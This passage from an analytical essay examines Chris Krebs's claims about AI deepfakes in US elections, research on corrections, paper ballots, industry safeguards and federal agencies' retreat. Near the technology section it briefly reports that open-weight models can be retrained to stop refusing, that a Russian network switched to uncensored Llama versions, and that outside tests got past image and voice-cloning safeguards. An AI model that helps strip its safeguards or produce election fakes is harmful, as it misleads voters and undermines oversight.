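Two days later Krebs discussed the video on *Face the Nation*. He described the recent Russian videos as "quite amateurish" and said their makers were "flooding the zone", according to CBS News. He said they avoided the methods that had exposed Russia's 2016 operation, which worked out of an office building in St Petersburg. Instead, they passed material through Telegram and X until Americans promoted it on their own accounts. He said Georgia's officials "were on it immediately and they knocked it down", which he called "hugely effective in maintaining trust of the process".

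By the following March, Krebs saw the same episode differently. Before Australia's election, he told Cyber Daily, a trade publication there, that the FBI had responded to the Georgia video within 24 hours, "but it doesn't matter, right?" He said false claims on social media far outstrip corrections that come "even an hour later".

In that interview he also said the Russians had used AI to generate the video. The public evidence does not establish this. The agencies said only that Russians had "manufactured" it, which could equally mean they hired somebody to read a script. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that used both actors and digital manipulation. An actor, perhaps with some editing, seems at least as likely as a fully generated video. Krebs gave no source, and he had not mentioned AI when he discussed the video in November. He also misremembered the story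 slightly, describing an illegal immigrant with a fake ID rather than a man who claimed to be a citizen.

If the man was an actor, the Georgia case does not directly test a forecast about AI-enabled fakes. It still tests the response, because officials have to answer a false video in much the same way whether or not it was made with AI. Detection was as fast as in New Hampshire, but officials had nothing like the telephone tracing system, which had led from a carrier to a customer whom American authorities could question and charge.

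Nobody appears to have been prosecuted over the Georgia video. On December 31, 2024, the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on a Moscow organisation that researchers connect with Storm-1516, saying it had used generative AI to produce disinformation and had manipulated a video about a vice-presidential candidate. Sanctions can freeze assets and make it harder to pay for American services, but they don't bring anyone to trial. Krebs's third step was therefore always the weakest one for foreign fakes, and his own example involved a domestic culprit.

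### How far corrections reach

Research supports part of what Krebs said in March 2025. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced about 126,000 stories that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The researchers compared true stories with false ones, not false stories with their own corrections, so the result doesn't prove that corrections cannot catch up, although it is often cited as proof.

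Chengcheng Shao and colleagues, who built a tool for tracking misinformation at Indiana University, found that the sharing of fact-checks typically lagged the sharing of false stories by 10 to 20 hours. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with records of Americans' web browsing during the 2016 campaign, and found that fact-checks of fake news articles almost never reached the people who had read those articles. Their study is probably the best evidence for Krebs's pessimism, although it covers websites and would miss corrections seen on television.

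Attaching a correction to the false post avoids some of this problem. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied Community Notes, the system through which users of X write and rate corrections that appear under a post. They estimated that once a note appeared, it cut reposts by nearly half. Over the whole life of the post, however, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note arrived. If officials can answer a video on its first day, there is more sharing left to prevent.

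People who do see a correction tend to learn from it. Fact-checks that Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Learning the facts may not change people's political loyalties, though. In Porter and Wood's earlier American study with Nyhan and Reifler, corrections of Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without making them like him less.

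In New Hampshire, the correction almost certainly reached more people than the fake. The call went to fewer than 10,000 phones, while national news organisations covered the warning on Monday. A large audience also learned from that coverage that somebody could now copy a president's voice for $150, which may have added to the general suspicion Krebs worried about. By contrast, anyone on X could keep sharing the Georgia video, but Raffensperger was well placed to rebut it. He is a Republican and was denying a story that suited his own party's campaign, so Republicans had less reason to dismiss him as partisan.

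"It doesn't matter" is therefore too strong. Krebs's more careful point in the interview was that people share a claim when it "aligns with their prior beliefs", whatever its quality. A fast correction will do little to persuade someone who wants the story to be true, but it can still help a voter who is unsure whether to go to the polls on Tuesday, or an editor deciding whether to run a story.

### The 1 per cent argument

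Krebs told Cyber Daily that fast answers might not be enough because foreign operators "drop seeds" by the hundreds. He compared this to spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to particular people and needs only a few victims to succeed. A conversion rate of 1 per cent, he said, "is going to get them what they want".

He did not define conversion, but he probably meant that one fake in a hundred spreads widely. If operators release 300 fakes, three will spread widely on average, and officials could truthfully say that 99% of the fakes had failed. If each fake has an independent 1% chance of spreading widely, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

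Krebs used the 1 per cent figure as an illustration and cited no data for it. The fakes are also not independent, because a group reuses the same accounts, go-betweens and style. Although a large campaign gives its operators more chances, it also gives investigators more evidence. Exposing one video helps them recognise the next, and the agencies relied partly on earlier Russian videos when they attributed the Georgia one.

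The phishing comparison also makes success look too easy. An attacker who gets one employee's password is inside the network and may need nothing else. But some people who see a widely shared video already agreed with it, and others will see it only in a post calling it fake, so three popular fakes could affect a close election or change nothing.

The argument fits what Krebs had said earlier. In May 2024, after expressing confidence about detection, he forecast a "steady drum beat". The 1 per cent argument explains how that could happen, because even if nearly every fake is caught quickly, the few that spread can still do damage. In September he told Brennan that foreign governments ran several efforts at once and that not all of them "will break through", according to CBS News.

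Krebs came to put less value on catching fakes. In May, he saw quick detection as a reason not to fear any single fake, and in November he thought a quick rebuttal had protected trust in Georgia's election. The following March, he dismissed that rebuttal. The occasion may explain some of the change. Two days before an election, he had good reason to reassure American voters, while in March he was warning Australians about what might be coming. But he offered no new evidence that the Georgia rebuttal had failed.

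His own arithmetic suggests that fast corrections could help, but that operators could offset them by releasing more fakes. If corrections halved the success rate to 0.5%, the chance of at least one of 300 fakes succeeding would fall from about 95% to 78%. Releasing 600 would bring it back to about 95%. At the $150 that Carpenter charged for his recording, the extra 300 would cost $45,000, not counting the expense of getting people to watch them.

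## Preparing election offices, voters and technology companies

A correction reaches only some of the people who saw a fake, so what officials, voters and companies do beforehand matters. Most of Krebs's advice on preparing would have made sense even without AI.

### Election offices

Krebs wanted election offices to be able to prove a result, which requires paper records. In August 2023 he told Garrett that less than 80% of ballots had a paper record in 2016, compared with about 95% in 2020, according to CBS News. The first figure came from a study by David Becker's Center for Election Innovation and Research. By May 2024 Krebs thought the share was "probably closer to 98". Pennsylvania and Georgia, where the 2020 results were very close, were among the states that had switched to paper since 2016. He said the few votes still recorded only electronically were cast that way for accessibility,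 for example by voters with impaired sight.

Paper ballots let officials check the machines' counts. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and compare each by hand with the machine's reading of it. They need to check more ballots when the race is closer. With at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result, and if every ballot matches, they can stop after roughly 60 ballots when the margin is ten points and about 620 when it is one point. If they find too many errors, they keep going, up to a full hand count. Georgia's presidential race in 2020 was so close that officials counted all of its roughly five million ballots by hand. They found a few thousand that some counties had missed, and Biden still won.

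Deepfakes cannot change a paper ballot, but paper ballots do little to reassure voters who already distrust the count. Trump's voters thought the 2024 election was run far better than the 2020 election, but his victory is a more likely explanation than the small increase in paper ballots.

Fakes can also be about paper ballots. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail ballots marked for Trump. The county said within hours that the envelopes were not genuine, and federal agencies attributed the video to Russia.

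Krebs also opposed single-day voting, which Trump promised in a clip Brennan played in May 2024. Krebs said people fall ill or have car accidents, and an early failure could have a "cascading, catastrophic impact" on turnout. According to CBS News, he preferred the existing system of early, mail and absentee voting because weeks of voting let officials find and fix problems.

Early voting is a good defence against fakes meant to keep people at home. New Hampshire was one of only three states without early in-person voting, as Becker noted that September, so most of the Democrats who received the Biden robocall two days before the primary had probably not voted yet. In Georgia, about four million people, roughly three-quarters of the eventual total, had voted by the time early voting closed on November 1, 2024. A false message about polling places that weekend could have kept only the remaining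 quarter at home. But the Russian video released on October 31 was about fraud, and people who have already voted can still believe that others cheated.

A longer voting period also gives disinformation operators more to misrepresent. The Bucks County video was plausible because real mail ballots were in circulation. Mail voting also has problems unrelated to disinformation. In September 2024, state election officials warned that the Postal Service was returning unusual amounts of election mail as undeliverable. Becker advised people voting by mail to request and return their ballots early.

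### Voters

When Brennan asked how people at home should find the truth after the Springfield rumour, Krebs recommended mainstream news outlets and public officials willing to put their names to a claim. He said voters who read that a registration date had changed or a polling place had closed should check with their local election office or secretary of state. According to CBS News, he also recommended TrustedInfo2024, a campaign by the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors, then in its third election cycle. The campaign tells voters who their election officials are and directs them to those officials' websites, but it doesn't rule on individual rumours.

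People can follow this advice without becoming good at spotting deepfakes. A New Hampshire Democrat who heard Biden's voice on the phone could ask the state whether voting on Tuesday would stop her from voting in November. The answer didn't depend on whether the voice was real.

The advice works less well when a voter has no doubts or distrusts the official. Many of Trump's supporters believed the Springfield rumour despite official denials. Experiments with messages about elections themselves have had more encouraging results. In a study published in 2025, John Carey and colleagues tested two kinds of message in the United States and Brazil. One quoted sources speaking against their political interest, such as Republicans vouching for an election their party had lost. The other explained in advance how officials protect the vote. Both increased confidence in elections and reduced belief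 in fraud claims. TrustedInfo2024 could use either, although ordinary voters, unlike survey participants, can ignore the messages.

Deepfakes can also imitate officials whom election workers trust. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, used a deepfake of himself in training exercises for election workers before the 2024 vote. The best protection is for staff who receive an unusual instruction to call back on a number they already have.

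### Technology companies

In May 2024 Krebs said social media platforms should look out for AI content, and AI companies should make sure nobody could manipulate their products. At the Munich Security Conference that February, 20 companies had already promised something similar in an accord on deceptive AI in elections. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs, whose voice generator Carpenter had used for the robocall a month earlier.

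The accord covered convincing AI audio, video and images that faked candidates or election officials, or gave voters false information about how to vote. It left out text, which foreign influence operations were already using AI to write. The companies promised to assess their models, "seek" to detect deceptive content on their platforms, respond to it appropriately, and tell the public what they were doing. They did not promise to remove deceptive content, and nobody could penalise a company that did nothing.

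Some companies did act, including OpenAI, which said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the election. OpenAI also sent people with questions about voting to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries of state. The number of refusals shows that the filter was working, but it doesn't measure how many requests got past it.

Outside tests found large gaps in safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make election disinformation with four image generators and succeeded in 41% of 160 attempts. That result, published in March 2024, mostly reflects the companies' starting point. In May the Center reported that six voice-cloning tools had produced convincing fakes of politicians in about 80% of 240 attempts. In August X, which had signed the accord, released an image generator that readily produced images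 of Trump and Harris in invented scenes.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had asked the signatories for details, was disappointed that few offered a clear way to report impersonation. In a February 2025 review of the accord, the Brennan Center for Justice found that companies had reported some useful steps, but that it was hard to judge whether they had kept their commitments without common measures and independent checks.

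Labels showing a file's origin have also disappointed. In an interview broadcast just before Krebs's appearance in May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained how they might work. A publisher would embed a record of origin in each file. If someone removed the record or altered the file, software could use a digital fingerprint of the original to search the internet for copies. Smith hoped CBS would be "at the forefront of this", according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," May 28, 2023* (2023). But the record is useful only if platforms read and display it. When *Washington Post* journalists uploaded a labelled AI video to eight platforms in 2025, only one told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

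Krebs acknowledged a deeper problem, the availability of what he called "opensource models". A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, which is how OpenAI caught operators linked to Russia, China and Iran. A company can do none of this with an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. The user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and no one else sees what it produces. In 2025 Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, reported that a Russian network of fake news sites had moved from OpenAI's models to its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama. Safeguards at the big AI companies may have made the network's work harder, but they did not stop it.

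Platforms can still act on what such models produce, because an operator needs an audience. Krebs's request to the platforms was therefore more important than his request to the AI developers. It was also more controversial because it raised the question of what the government could say to the platforms.

### The federal government

Krebs thought the federal government was badly organised to deal with AI deepfakes and disinformation. In May 2023 he again called for a digital agency to handle technology, cybersecurity and disinformation, as he had the previous year at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He thought AI might finally force this change, which he compared with the government reorganisations of 1939 and after the September 11 attacks. He also saw "an opportunity to look at licensing" for large language models, though not necessarily for the apps built on them. He did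 not expect rules to come quickly. He suspected that companies asking for regulation also wanted protection from blame when somebody misused their products.

By March 2024 he sounded content with much less. Biden's AI order required developers to tell the government about very large models and share safety test results, which he told Solomon "hardly seems onerous". He said the order's threshold was about four times the computing power behind the most advanced public model. The order therefore added almost nothing to the defences against deepfakes in 2024, and a licence for large language models would not have covered a specialised voice cloner like the one Carpenter used. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

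Congress has not created a digital agency. A Senate Commerce Committee report cited Krebs's former agency, CISA, as a warning to lawmakers considering new AI agencies, saying the Biden administration had turned CISA into "an unaccountable censorship agency". The charge is loaded, but the worry is reasonable, because an agency with power over both AI companies and disinformation would have great influence over what people can say. Krebs did not explain how he would limit that influence.

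His case for action against foreign operators, such as US Cyber Command's reported disruption of Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2018 midterms, was stronger. But as he acknowledged, the First Amendment protects Americans who repeat a foreign story. That leaves few options. In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid popular American commentators. The charges concerned hidden foreign funding and money laundering. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, who said they had been deceived, and the videos were legal.

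### Censorship and *Murthy v. Missouri*

In 2020, when Krebs ran CISA under Trump's first administration, election officials sent the agency posts that appeared to contain false information about voting, and CISA forwarded them to the platforms. It called this practice switchboarding. Critics object that any message from a federal agency puts pressure on the company that receives it, because the same government can investigate, regulate or sue that company. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users made that argument in court, and in July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech.

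In *US officials worry about 'chilling effect' on combating election disinformation*, Fung and Lyngaas quote Krebs's reply that these contacts were "completely appropriate and on solid legal footing" with or without the order, but that officials would become more cautious anyway. The evidence in the case partly supported him, since it showed that agencies had pointed out possible violations of the platforms' own rules. In a separate case involving Trump, Twitter's lawyers testified that officials had not demanded removals or threatened punishment. An FBI agent testified in the Missouri case that platforms acted on about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. Companies evidently felt free to refuse, but many posts came down after the government complained.

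The order made exceptions for foreign meddling and for lies about how to vote. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook official, pointed out that cautious government lawyers might not use the exceptions, since nobody can be certain at first that a post is foreign. Krebs's First Amendment problem also arises here, because foreign operators pass their stories to real Americans as quickly as they can.

The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the order 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) without deciding whether officials had broken the law. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of a particular official's actions. They could not, partly because platforms had begun removing their COVID-19 posts before most of the contacts they complained of. The Court therefore neither rejected nor endorsed Krebs's view of the law.

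Krebs was right about federal agencies' caution in dealing with social media companies. The FBI stopped sharing information about foreign influence with the companies in 2023 and resumed only after more than six months, and CISA said it had contacted none of them on that year's election day, according to Michigan Public (2024). Axios' *Supreme Court decision can't defrost chilling effect on disinformation research, experts warn* (2024) notes that CISA had decided to end switchboarding before the ruling. Krebs told Axios that the greatest long-term damage was to outside researchers, whose work had shown who was spreading falsehoods and how the falsehoods travelled. "We're going to be worse off because of that," he said. He was not neutral, since his business partner, Alex Stamos, had founded the best-known of these research groups, at Stanford.

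Public statements avoid much of the legal difficulty. In August 2024, nine days after Politico reported the hack of Trump's campaign, US agencies publicly blamed Iran. When the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the stolen dossier on JD Vance in September, Meta blocked links to it under its own rule against hacked material from foreign influence operations. Uren (2024) argues in *Responding To Election Interference At Warp Speed* that the quick attribution let Meta block the links without having to judge for itself who was responsible. Klippenstein thought the press should not suppress newsworthy documents to help the government fight foreign influence. Uren suggests a warning label instead of a block, which would answer most of that objection.

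### What remained in 2026

The legal settlements of 2026 had less effect than the change in politics. In March, the Trump administration ended the Missouri case by agreeing that CISA and two health agencies would not threaten platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, or "unilaterally direct or veto" their decisions, in the terms quoted by the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the agreement lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' accounts on five platforms. Agencies may still give companies information to use as they wish, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, so on paper CISA could still pass on a tip about a fake.

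CISA has fewer people to do so, and less reason to try after the president ordered an investigation of Krebs for similar work. Its staff fell from 3,387 before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 by mid-December 2025, according to House hearing figures reported by CyberScoop. The agency also stopped funding the service that election offices had used to share warnings about cyber threats, and Rumor Control, the website it used in 2020 to answer false claims, is defunct. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that Trump's 2027 budget proposed cutting another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs, and that election officials fear the agency has been compromised.

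That distrust may matter more than the staffing. CISA could never give states orders, so it was useful only if officials were willing to call it. By July 2026, some officials were taking legal precautions against the federal government, after firings at the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, and a Justice Department warning about voter rolls. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes officials choosing between following federal directives they distrust and risking a criminal investigation. State networks can share warnings and train staff, but they can't break into a Russian server or intercept the messages that identify who is using it.

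The FBI's work on foreign influence shrank too. In a February 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. That limit would probably make a case like the one against the RT employees harder to bring.

Platforms were already doing less to police false claims before Trump returned to office. In 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that the 2020 election was stolen, which Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, called "the most alarming thing to me". Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users. Companies still remove some foreign networks, as X did in October 2026, but each decides how much effort to make.

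Paper ballots, early voting and local officials' websites have lasted better because states and counties control them. Thirty states also control their own disclaimer rules for AI political ads. California passed two stricter deepfake laws in 2024, after a parody video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice spread on X. One restricted deceptive election deepfakes, and the other required large platforms to block or label them. A federal judge struck down both in 2025, the first for violating the First Amendment and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Disclaimer rules have a better chance in court, but Russian operators posting under invented names will ignore them.
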